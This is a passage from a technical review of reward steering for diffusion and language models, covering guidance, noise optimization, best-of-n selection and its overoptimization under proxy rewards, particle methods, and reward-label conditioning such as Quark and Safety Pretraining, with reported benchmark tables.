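- **Masked brightness.** The reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere. Ordinary guidance removed the welder whom the prompt asked for, and damped guidance did not.
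- **ImageReward.** This network predicts human preferences. With ordinary guidance, an archaeologist had no brush, and a scene that should have been split above and below ground became a single scene. With damping, both images followed their prompts.

The pictures support the claim that damping reduces over-optimization, but four images per setting are too few to show how often it helps. The damped and ordinary runs also differed in both guidance strength and schedule. In the blueness test with the artist, for example, ordinary guidance used λ = 50, while the damped version used a nominal λ of 100 with σ = 0.1, so its λ started at about 33 and reached 100 only at the end.

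The fourth reward came from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Dandapanthula and Boffi asked it whether an image clearly showed a neon sign with the word "ECLIPSE", and used the log-odds of "yes" as the reward. For this test they report numbers, based on 20 images per method. The table gives the average probability of "yes" for a single image and for the best of 4 or 16:

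| Method | 1 image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guided, 1 look-ahead sample | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guided, 8 look-ahead samples | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guided, 1 look-ahead sample, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance made the sign less likely to pass the test it was steering toward. The drop from 0.781 to 0.626 is probably real, although the uncertainties are about ±0.07 and ±0.10. Damping turned the drop into a small gain, but all four methods scored nearly the same when there were 16 images to choose from. Choosing the best of several unguided images was also a better use of computing time than guidance. An image guided with eight look-ahead samples took 37 to 76 seconds, and an unguided one took 7 to 15 seconds. Four unguided images took slightly less time than one guided image, and the best of the four scored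 0.885, compared with 0.776 for the guided image.

These tests measured no reward other than the one used for steering. The pictures suggest that ordinary guidance often made images match their prompts less well, and there is no numerical evidence that images made with damped guidance matched their prompts better than unguided ones.

### Optimizing the starting noise

Another way to steer is to change the random noise the sampler uses, without changing the score. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) generates an image, computes how its reward depends on the noise, adjusts the noise to raise the reward, and repeats. To keep the images realistic, it penalizes noise that would be improbable in ordinary sampling.

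Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that restricting the noise is not enough because a small change in noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a simplified sampler that starts from a number z. At each step it multiplies the current number by θ, which is greater than 1, and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². After many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting points z and z′ is close to

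(θ² − 1)/(2σ²) · (z − z′)².

With σ = 1 and starting points 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.015 for θ = 2 but 50 for θ = 100, so no single limit on the change in noise keeps the outputs close for every model. For any one model in this example, a small enough change does keep them close. The proof does not show how small the change must be for a real image model. For real models, Zhai and colleagues support their argument with pictures in which tiny changes to the noise produce clearly different images.

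Their method, MIRA, instead penalizes the KL divergence between the images that the optimized noise z can produce and those that the original noise z₀ can produce. Nobody can compute this directly, so they replace it with

Σₜ σₜ² (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²),

where s is the score along each sampling path and σₜ² is the variance of the noise at step t. The derivation begins with a valid upper bound on the KL divergence but then makes several approximations. The resulting formula becomes negative whenever the scores along the new path are larger, which a KL divergence never does. It therefore discourages changes in one direction only, and the case for it rests on experiments.

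The main test used Stable Diffusion v1.5, 45 animal prompts and an aesthetic score predicted by a network. CLIPScore, the measure of prompt matching, played no part in the steering. The language model GPT-4o also compared each steered image with an unsteered one:

| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Preferred to unsteered image | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.37 | not reported | – | 0.04 |
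| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% | 1.6 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% | 5 |

DNO greatly raised the proxy reward, but GPT-4o preferred the unsteered images more often than not. MIRA achieved only a small fraction of that gain but kept its images much closer to the base model's. On CMMD, a measure of distance between sets of images, MIRA's images were 0.063 from the base model's, compared with 0.281 for DNO's. MIRA also had the highest CLIPScore of the eight steering methods compared. Without a CLIPScore for unsteered images, though, we can't tell whether MIRA raised this reward or only lowered it less than the other methods did.

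People also preferred MIRA to DNO, choosing its images in 80 percent of comparisons in a study with 100 participants. On the larger model SDXL, with a different reward, the figure was only 56 percent. GPT-4o's judgments deserve less weight because it was instructed to avoid oversaturated and oversharpened images, the faults that MIRA was designed to prevent. Even with that instruction, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to best-of-50 only 53 percent of the time when both methods had the same amount of time.

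### Cheaper guidance through one attention block

Gradient guidance is slow partly because it has to work back through the entire network to compute how the reward depends on the noisy image. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) avoids most of this work. Modern image models consist of a series of blocks with *attention*, which lets each part of an image use information from other parts. Numbers called attention logits determine how much each part contributes.

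At each sampling step, RadAG predicts the finished image and computes how its reward depends on the attention logits in one late block. It then shifts these logits in the direction that *lowers* the reward and reruns the network from that block onward. This gives a second, deliberately worse prediction. If v is the normal prediction and v_adv the worse one, the sampler follows

v + w · (v − v_adv).

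This has the same form as classifier-free guidance but uses the worse prediction in place of the unconditional one. Stopping the gradient calculation at the chosen block makes the backward pass through the image model more than six times as fast.

Jeon and Kim prove that if the worse prediction lowers the reward by a small amount Δ, the guided prediction raises it by about wΔ. The result applies to the predicted finished image at one step and to small shifts in the logits. It does not guarantee a higher reward for the final image or establish which distribution the samples follow.

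They tested two sizes of the image model FLUX.2-klein on 5,000 image captions, steering toward either PickScore, a network that predicts human preferences, or an aesthetic score. The table gives the PickScore results for the smaller model. NoiseTilt, like DPS, backpropagates the reward through the whole network. HPSv2 is another predictor of human preferences.

| Method | PickScore (used for steering) | CLIP score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
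|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 22.89 | 26.46 | 1.07 | 0.296 |
| DPS | 23.03 | 26.51 | 1.09 | 0.297 |
| NoiseTilt | 24.95 | 26.60 | 1.16 | 0.316 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 26.77 | 1.20 | 0.321 |

RadAG raised every reward in the table, including the three it did not use for steering. Jeon and Kim measured 12 of these held-out scores across both model sizes and both steering rewards, and RadAG raised all of them above the unsteered model's. By contrast, FreeDoM, an older gradient method, raised the aesthetic score but lowered ImageReward on both models.

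The held-out scores are good evidence that RadAG did more than exploit errors specific to one network. They are weaker evidence about what people would prefer, because PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 were all trained on human preferences and may share errors. Jeon and Kim also tuned the guidance strength on separate captions, so the results do not show what happens with stronger guidance.

RadAG took 30 to 65 percent less time than the other reward-based methods in these tests. On the smaller model, it still took about three times as long as unsteered sampling (1.86 seconds per image compared with 0.61). On another model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FreeDoM had a higher PickScore than RadAG, but RadAG had the highest CLIP score and took less than half as long.

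## Drawing many samples and keeping the best

Selection requires only a score for each output, so unlike gradient guidance, it works with rewards that aren't differentiable, such as a pass-or-fail test or a human judge's rating. The simplest form is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. That output is always in the base model's support, because the base model produced it.

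### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Let u be an output's percentile by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw, u is uniform. The winner of n draws falls below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the base model is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

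KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If the rewards in the base distribution follow N(0,1), as in the bell-curve example, best-of-n compares with exact tilting as follows:

| n | Average reward, best-of-n | KL from base | Average reward, tilt with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 |

The exponential tilt gives the highest expected reward possible at a given KL divergence from the base model, but best-of-n comes close. The weakness of best-of-n is that each further gain takes many more samples. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward of the best sample rises above the mean only about as fast as √(2 log n) standard deviations, so going from 16 samples to 1,000 adds less than 1.5 standard deviations.

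The formula assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers had used it as an exact value. If a model has two equally likely outputs with different rewards, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. For long texts δ is usually tiny. If δ is one in a million and n = 16, the error is below 0.0005.

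### Why the true reward can fall

An extra candidate replaces the current winner only if its proxy reward is higher, so the winner's average proxy reward never falls as the number of candidates, n, grows. The winner's average percentile in the proxy's ranking is n/(n + 1), so when n is large, the winner's true reward depends almost entirely on the true reward of the outputs the proxy ranks highest.

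Suppose that 99 percent of a model's outputs are ordinary, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy scores them correctly. The other 1 percent are worthless, but the proxy gives them a perfect score of 1. Best-of-n then returns a worthless output whenever it draws one, and the average true reward is

0.99ⁿ · n/(n + 1).

The expected true reward of the selected output rises from 0.50 for a single draw to a peak of 0.82 at n = 9 or 10, then falls to 0.36 at n = 100. Best-of-100 therefore does worse than no selection, even though the proxy is right about 99 outputs in 100.

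In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward from best-of-n rose and fell according to

R(d) = d · (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted was d · (α − β log d).

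Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true reward stayed high under more selection. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues attribute the βd term mainly to outputs that are unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

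Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a KL limit chosen for one method does not carry over to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward instead of KL.

Their experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

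σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, this is the last column of the table above. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), the comparisons do not contain enough information to support any further gain.

A test of how the peak true reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak grew in line with √(log M), which explained 99 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and growth proportional to √M or M fitted much worse. Both logarithmic fits imply poor returns from adding comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

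### Coverage, and a more cautious way to select

How much can selection achieve with an imperfect proxy? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer in terms of two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the base model's outputs. The other is a coverage coefficient C, which compares the base model π_ref with some better policy π* that the user would like to match:

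C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over outputs y drawn from π*.

If 5 percent of the base model's answers are correct and π* gives only those, C is 20. A higher C means worse coverage.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε,

provided that n is at least about C · log(1/ε). The first term shrinks as n grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good one. The second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as before, including an output that the proxy badly overrates. In the example with worthless outputs, ε is 0.1, so at n = 100 the second term is already 1, the whole range of the reward.

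Huang and colleagues also prove that the harm from a large n can actually occur. For any n, some problems with good coverage have a shortfall of about √n · ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with the best n, best-of-n is only guaranteed to keep the shortfall to about (Cε²)^(1/3), while no method can guarantee less than about √C · ε. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.13 and 0.04, ignoring constants and logarithms.

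Best-of-n does match the limit under a stricter form of coverage, where π* never makes any output much more likely than the base model does. When answers are either right or wrong, and π* picks evenly among the base model's right answers, the strict and ordinary coverage coefficients are equal. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to optimal.

Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It multiplies each output's probability by

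max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where r̂ is the proxy reward, β sets the caution and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs below the cutoff disappear. Above it, the weight grows in a straight line with the proxy reward, where a tilt's weight would grow exponentially, so no output can become very much more likely than it was. The program draws a batch of outputs, solves for λ, and then goes through candidates one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

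With β = ε/√C, the shortfall is at most a constant times √C · ε, which matches the limit. Once the number of samples reaches 1/β, up to logarithmic factors, drawing more never weakens the guarantee.

In the example with worthless outputs, β = 0.03 gives a cutoff of 0.76, and the top outputs become 7.9 times as likely. The worthless ones therefore make up 7.9 percent of the results, and the average true reward is 0.85, however many samples the user draws. The best exponential tilt by the same proxy and the best choice of n both reach 0.82.

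The user still has to choose β without knowing C or ε. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each task but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which favours their method. The table shows the increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, in percent. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Proxy (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-8,192 | MMLU, pessimism |
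|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

The uncertainties are about ±1 on GSM8K and ±5 or 6 on MMLU, so the only clear difference is for the weakest proxy on GSM8K. There, best-of-n did worse than no selection, and pessimism prevented this. With a good proxy, best-of-n did little harm.

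### Selecting before the samples are finished

Best-of-n spends as much computing time on hopeless candidates as on the winner. Choosing among partial outputs at intervals avoids some of this waste. Beirami and colleagues note that doing so in language models generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL with a tenth as many samples. For diffusion models, the standard version is a *particle method*, also called sequential Monte Carlo:

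1. Start n samples, called particles, from independent noise.
2. Denoise all of them to a checkpoint.
3. Estimate the final reward of each particle, for instance by scoring Tweedie's prediction of the finished image.
4. Give each particle the weight exp(λ · (new estimate − estimate at the last checkpoint)).
5. Draw n particles from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to these weights. Promising particles get copied and poor ones disappear.
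6. Continue to the next checkpoint. The copies drift apart because the sampler adds fresh noise to each.

Suppose four particles have improved by 0, 0, 1 and 2 since the last checkpoint, and λ = 1. Their weights are 1, 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so on average the particle that improved most gets 2.4 of the four places, and each of the two that didn't improve gets 0.33.

The weights use the change in the estimate so that earlier selection does not count twice. These changes add up along any path, so if the last checkpoint uses the true reward r of the finished output, the product of the weights is exp(λ r(x₀)), up to a constant. As n grows, the particles therefore approach the reward-tilted distribution even if the intermediate estimates are poor. But with few particles, bad estimates do lasting harm, because a particle dropped early cannot be recovered. The survivors may also all descend from one ancestor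 and look alike.

Particles can also follow gradient guidance between checkpoints. Each weight is then also multiplied by the probability of the step under the base sampler divided by its probability under the guided one. As n grows, this cancels the bias of the guidance, including the bias from using too few look-ahead samples. Twisted diffusion sampling (TDS) works this way and is mainly for conditional generation. DAS applies sequential Monte Carlo to rewards and gradually strengthens the tilt during sampling. Feynman–Kac (FK) steering generalizes the six steps above.

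One comparison suggests that resampling on early predictions may be no better than best-of-n when there are few particles. In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) ran FK steering with four particles on two versions of Stable Diffusion. All the selection methods used ImageReward as the reward, and separate programs checked whether the images contained what the prompt described. On GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, FK steering scored 53.0 on the older model and 61.4 on the newer one, SDXL. Best-of-4 scored 53.9 and 63.0 with the same amount of denoising. This is probably because a one-step prediction from a noisy image is too blurred to show details such as whether the second bird is yellow.

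### Short look-ahead runs

Gourabathina and colleagues propose TRAILMIX, which replaces the one-step prediction with a preview. At each checkpoint, it runs each particle to the end in a few coarse denoising steps, scores the resulting image, and returns to the saved noisy state.

The method also sets λ automatically. The user chooses a target for the average reward, and at each checkpoint the program finds the smallest λ at which the weighted average of the previews' rewards reaches that target. If the model already handles a prompt well, λ stays near zero and selection barely changes the particles. Harder prompts get a larger λ and therefore stronger selection. Because the program has only a few previews, it can only estimate the weakest tilt that meets the target.

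The table gives the results on SDXL. RareBench tests unusual combinations of objects, with GPT-4o as the judge, and "numeracy" is another test of object counts. The last two columns show the compute used per prompt.

| Method | RareBench, several objects | GenEval | Numeracy | Denoiser runs | Images scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 55.4 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 200 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 57.6 | 800 | 4 |
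| Best-of-8 | 62.7 | 69.2 | 60.0 | 1,600 | 8 |
| FK steering, 4 particles | 60.0 | 61.4 | 55.9 | 800 | 24 |
| TRAILMIX, 4 particles | 69.0 | 69.4 | 60.7 | 928 | 12 |

Every steered method beat the unsteered model on measures not used for steering, which is good evidence that selecting by ImageReward makes images match their prompts better. TRAILMIX roughly matched best-of-8 on GenEval and numeracy with 42 percent less denoising, and did clearly better on rare combinations. It beat both best-of-n and FK steering on GenEval at every size from 4 to 64 particles, but did worse than both with two particles.

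These scores measure how well images match the prompt, not how varied they are. TRAILMIX also returns only the highest-scoring image at the end, so its output does not follow the tilted distribution even with unlimited particles.

### Adding gradients to selection

Selection can only choose among what the base sampler produces. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) combines selection with gradient guidance in a method called UniCoDe. It extends CoDe, which runs several samples in parallel and keeps the most promising one every few steps. UniCoDe nudges each sample along the gradient of the reward before selecting.

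They steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 toward a higher aesthetic score, using prompts that named animals. All figures are relative to the unsteered model. CMMD, used earlier to compare MIRA with DNO, measures the distance between sets of images.

| Method | Aesthetic score | CMMD | Match to prompt (CLIP) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDe, 4 samples | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.001 | 22 |
| CoDe, 40 samples | 1.19 | 1.92 | 1.003 | 180 |
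| FreeDoM (gradients only) | 1.27 | 3.14 | 0.983 | not reported |
| UniCoDe, 4 samples | 1.60 | 3.24 | 1.003 | 37 |

UniCoDe raised the steered reward three times as much as CoDe did with 40 samples, and took a fifth of the time. Most of the improvement came from the gradients. More elaborate selection rules changed the score by at most about 0.02.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that UniCoDe avoids reward hacking, because the images still match their prompts. The CLIP score supports the claim that they match, but it barely changed for any of the selection methods, while the distance from the base model's images more than tripled. An image can show the right animal and still look unlike anything the base model would normally produce. The result was more convincing with PickScore as the reward, because UniCoDe achieved higher rewards than CoDe with less divergence from the base model.

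UniCoDe selects by reward alone, without the correction factor that a particle method needs after a guided step. Drawing more samples therefore would not bring its output closer to the tilted distribution.

### Rewards that make tilting easy or hard

A particle method approaches the tilt as the number of particles grows, but it may need impractically many. For some rewards, no method can sample the tilt efficiently. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies which tilts an algorithm can sample efficiently when it has the exact score of the base model at every noise level, assuming bounded data and allowing a small error in the output.

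**Linear rewards are easy.** For the reward v·x, the score of the noised tilted distribution is

v/αₜ + ∇ log pₜ(x + (hₜ/αₜ) v),

where hₜ = 1 − αₜ² is again the noise variance. The sampler evaluates the base model's score at a shifted point and adds a constant, with no look-ahead samples and no approximation. For N(0,1) data, the formula gives −x + αₜv, the exact guidance found earlier. A trained network may do less well, because early in sampling αₜ is close to zero and the shifted point lies far outside the noised data on which the network was trained. Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of score errors as an open problem.

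**Rewards that curve upward are easy if they depend on few directions.** Take the reward (v·x)²/2, which favours outputs far from zero along v on either side. If g is a random number from N(0,1), then

exp((v·x)²/2) = average of exp(g · (v·x)) over g.

The quadratic tilt is therefore a mixture of linear tilts of different strengths. The algorithm estimates how much each strength should contribute, picks one accordingly, and samples from that linear tilt. With k directions instead of one, it must search a k-dimensional grid of strengths, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with k. When the number of directions is unlimited, the problem is intractable.

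Moitra and colleagues extend this to other convex rewards in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*. They bound the reward from above with a smooth combination of its tangent planes. Tilting by that combination again gives a mixture of linear tilts, and they then reject some samples to correct for the difference between the combination and the reward. If L is the reward's steepest slope and R is the radius of the relevant region, (1 + 4LR)^k planes are enough for k directions. With LR = 10, one direction takes 41 planes, two take 1,681 and five take about 116 million.

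**Rewards that curve downward can be hard even in one direction.** The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 3, 2, 1 can, because 3 = 2 + 1. No known algorithm solves the problem efficiently for long lists of very large numbers.

Let w be a list of d whole numbers, and let the base model set each of the d coordinates of x to +1 or −1 at random, which assigns each number to one of two groups. The score of this model is easy to compute. Suppose we tilt the model by the reward −(d + 5)(w·x)². An equal split has a reward of 0. Any other split has a reward of −(d + 5) or less, and there are at most 2^d of these, so their combined weight is less than half a percent of the weight of a single equal split. If an equal split exists, a sample from the tilted model is therefore an equal split with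 probability at least 99.5 percent. An efficient sampler would thus give an efficient way to solve the partition problem, and with it every problem in the class NP, which computer scientists consider very unlikely. With 50 numbers and only one way to split them equally, best-of-n would need around 560 trillion draws.

Hitting a chosen value of a linear reward v·x can be intractable, even though pushing the same reward upward is always easy. This is because conditioning on a label a with Gaussian noise corresponds to the tilt −(a − v·x)²/2σ², which curves downward in the direction v.

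However, this result concerns only the worst case. It relies on numbers that grow exponentially with the length of the list. Moitra and colleagues do not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of those numbers, though they doubt that one exists. The result also does not show that steering a model of pictures or proteins resembles solving a partition problem.

Replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared distance each sample moves, a form of Wasserstein distance, can also remove the obstacle. The best strategy is then to draw x from the base model and replace it with the y that maximizes r(y) − λ‖x − y‖². This is a standard optimization problem that can be solved efficiently if the reward curves downward, but it can become hard if the reward curves upward.

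The two measures also lead to different samples. Moitra and colleagues illustrate this with data in two equal clusters around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward −0.15(x − 2)². Tilting keeps both clusters but leaves 11 percent of the samples in the left one. The Wasserstein version with λ = 0.15 moves every x to 1 + x/2, which puts the left cluster around 0. That is almost three standard deviations from the centre of either original cluster, where the base model produces very few samples.

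## Language models conditioned on a reward label

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word, and draws each from a distribution that depends on the text so far. To condition the model on reward, the developer scores each training text, writes the score in front of it as a word, number or special token, and trains the model to predict the text as usual. To generate text, the developer puts the best label in front of the prompt. Return-conditioned agents work the same way, but text is more predictable than a robot's surroundings. Choosing a token always adds that token to the text, so luck can affect the score only if the scoring is noisy.

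Labels are often coarse. For example, a developer might sort a model's outputs into fifths by reward and give each fifth its own label. A perfectly trained model conditioned on the top label would produce only the outputs in the top fifth, in their original proportions, so the average reward must rise unless all the rewards are equal. If the rewards follow N(0,1), the new average is 1.40 and the KL divergence from the base model is log 5, or 1.61. A tilt with the same divergence would raise the average to 1.79. The label is less efficient because it multiplies the probability of every output in the top fifth by the same factor, regardless of how high its reward is.

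### Sorting the model's own samples

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large with quantile labels in a loop:

1. Sample continuations of the training prompts and score them.
2. Add them to a pool of all earlier samples, sort the pool by reward, and split it into equal groups (five in most tests), each with its own label.
3. Train the model to predict each continuation from its prompt and label, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities.
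4. Sample again with the top label, and repeat.

A user cannot ask for more than the top label, but the loop keeps adding better samples to the pool, which raises the rewards that label stands for. In a validation test, Lu and colleagues generated 25 continuations per prompt. At least one was toxic for 18.3 percent of prompts when all the training samples came from the original model, and for 3.5 percent with the loop.

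On the main test, the figure was 52.0 percent for GPT-2, 4.4 percent for the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and 3.5 percent for Quark. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's, as measured by a larger language model. But the program that measured toxicity had also supplied the reward. Human raters confirmed the improvement over GPT-2, calling Quark's text less toxic in 21 percent of comparisons and GPT-2's in 7 percent. They were evenly split between Quark and PPO, at 12 percent each, although Quark did better on story-writing prompts. So the true reward probably rose, but Quark's advantage over PPO is doubtful.

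The output also followed the label across its whole range, with toxicity falling steadily from the worst label to the best.

### Ratings and numbers as labels

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single reward with several ratings, such as helpfulness and humour. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), the developer trains one model to predict these ratings, uses it to rate a collection of responses, and then trains a second model to write each response given its ratings as input. *HelpSteer* applied this method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using ratings from 0 to 4.

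Nothing in that training checks whether a generated response has the requested ratings, as *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out. Its revised version samples several responses y to a prompt x and trains the model toward the conditional distribution for ratings a,

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(y | x) · P(a | x, y),

where a reward model supplies the last factor. The original version may also damage fluency. In the reimplementation by *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), SteerLM moved far from the starting model and its text became very improbable under that model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, stayed close. The reimplementation differed from the original in several ways, so this is only a warning.

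In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote numerical rewards into the prompt, to one decimal place. When they fine-tuned a model on a single reward, the achieved reward rose with the requested one, and they saw potential for the model to extrapolate to higher requests. Their full method, however, conditions on several rewards at once and never requests more than the highest value of each in the data.

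Few training examples score highly on two conflicting rewards, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model generate 20,000 responses conditioned on reward labels near the best achievable trade-offs, discarded those that fell below a threshold on every reward, and trained on the rest. This improved the trade-off, and the method outperformed reinforcement learning on several pairs of rewards. But the same reward models supplied the labels and the final scores, so these results show gains only on proxy rewards.

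The reward-conditioned method took 153 GPU hours with two rounds of new samples, compared with 1,477 for reinforcement learning. Most of the saving comes from using one model for all five ways of weighting the rewards, while the reinforcement learning baseline needed a separate model for each, at about 295 hours per model. For a user with one fixed weighting, the saving would be closer to half.

### Labels from the start of training

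Fine-tuning introduces labels after a model has learned from unlabelled text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead used labels throughout *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens, with a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence or line of code. The average toxicity score of the samples fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with the good label.

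Reward-weighted regression, an alternative to conditional training, multiplies the training loss on each segment by an exponential of that segment's reward. With perfect training, this would produce a reward tilt of each segment. In experiments, it reduced bad output only slightly and harmed the model's general abilities. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary training on language tasks but did worse at writing working code.

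Introducing the reward labels earlier in training reduced leaks of personal information. The leakage score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and labelled only the harmful text. They inserted a warning tag at random places in each harmful passage, amounting to 5 percent of its length. During generation, their search also uses the tag to detect harm. It compares several possible continuations and drops the half after which the model is most likely to produce the tag.

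They also rewrote harmful text in an educational style and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. All the models received safety training and then further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after both stages.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
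| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with tagged harmful text | about 8% |

Tagging accounts for the last reduction, from 20 to about 8 percent. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the figure was about 30 percent. They conclude that tagging has to begin in pretraining, but that model was also trained without the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

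Labels can raise ability as well as safety. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", before each one. Labelling only the mathematics and code was enough to improve scores. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, the average score on eight tests rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and the score on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 35.8 to 50.2. The model trained without labels could also use them in its prompts, so the prompt wording alone does not explain the gain. In a related experiment that continued the training of an existing model, the model trained with labels did no better than the one trained without them when its prompt contained no label.

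These results are good evidence about true reward because the tests measured correct answers, not the grader's opinion. But performance on code did not always rise with the label. Cui and colleagues suspect that the grader overrated tidy, conventional code, in which case a model could produce code that matches a higher label and still write worse programs.

The benefit was less clear late in training. Cui and colleagues took a larger model already trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell from 92.1 to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them, so labels beat the ordinary method here mainly by making the drop smaller.

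### Why labelled bad text can beat deletion

If each label applied to a whole document, the data were unlimited and the network learned perfectly, conditioning on the label "good" would give the same result as deleting the bad documents before training, because the documents labelled "good" are the ones that deletion leaves. Any advantage of labelling must therefore come from limited data, imperfect learning, or prompts unlike anything in the filtered collection.

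Filtering out bad text can hurt a model because that text also teaches grammar, facts and reasoning. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering was competitive with other methods at reducing bad output, but on two of their three tasks it reduced the model's abilities more than any other method. In Quark, training only on the highest-reward group of samples cut toxicity further, but it made the text much less fluent and reduced the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect the model overfit to that small group.

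Unfamiliar prompts matter because users may supply bad text themselves. If the training data contain no insults, the model has no examples of polite text following one. When each sentence has its own label, the data include sentences labeled good that follow sentences labeled bad, so the model can learn to continue bad text with good text. A lack of such examples may help explain why the models of Maini and colleagues became less safe when trained only on the safest text.

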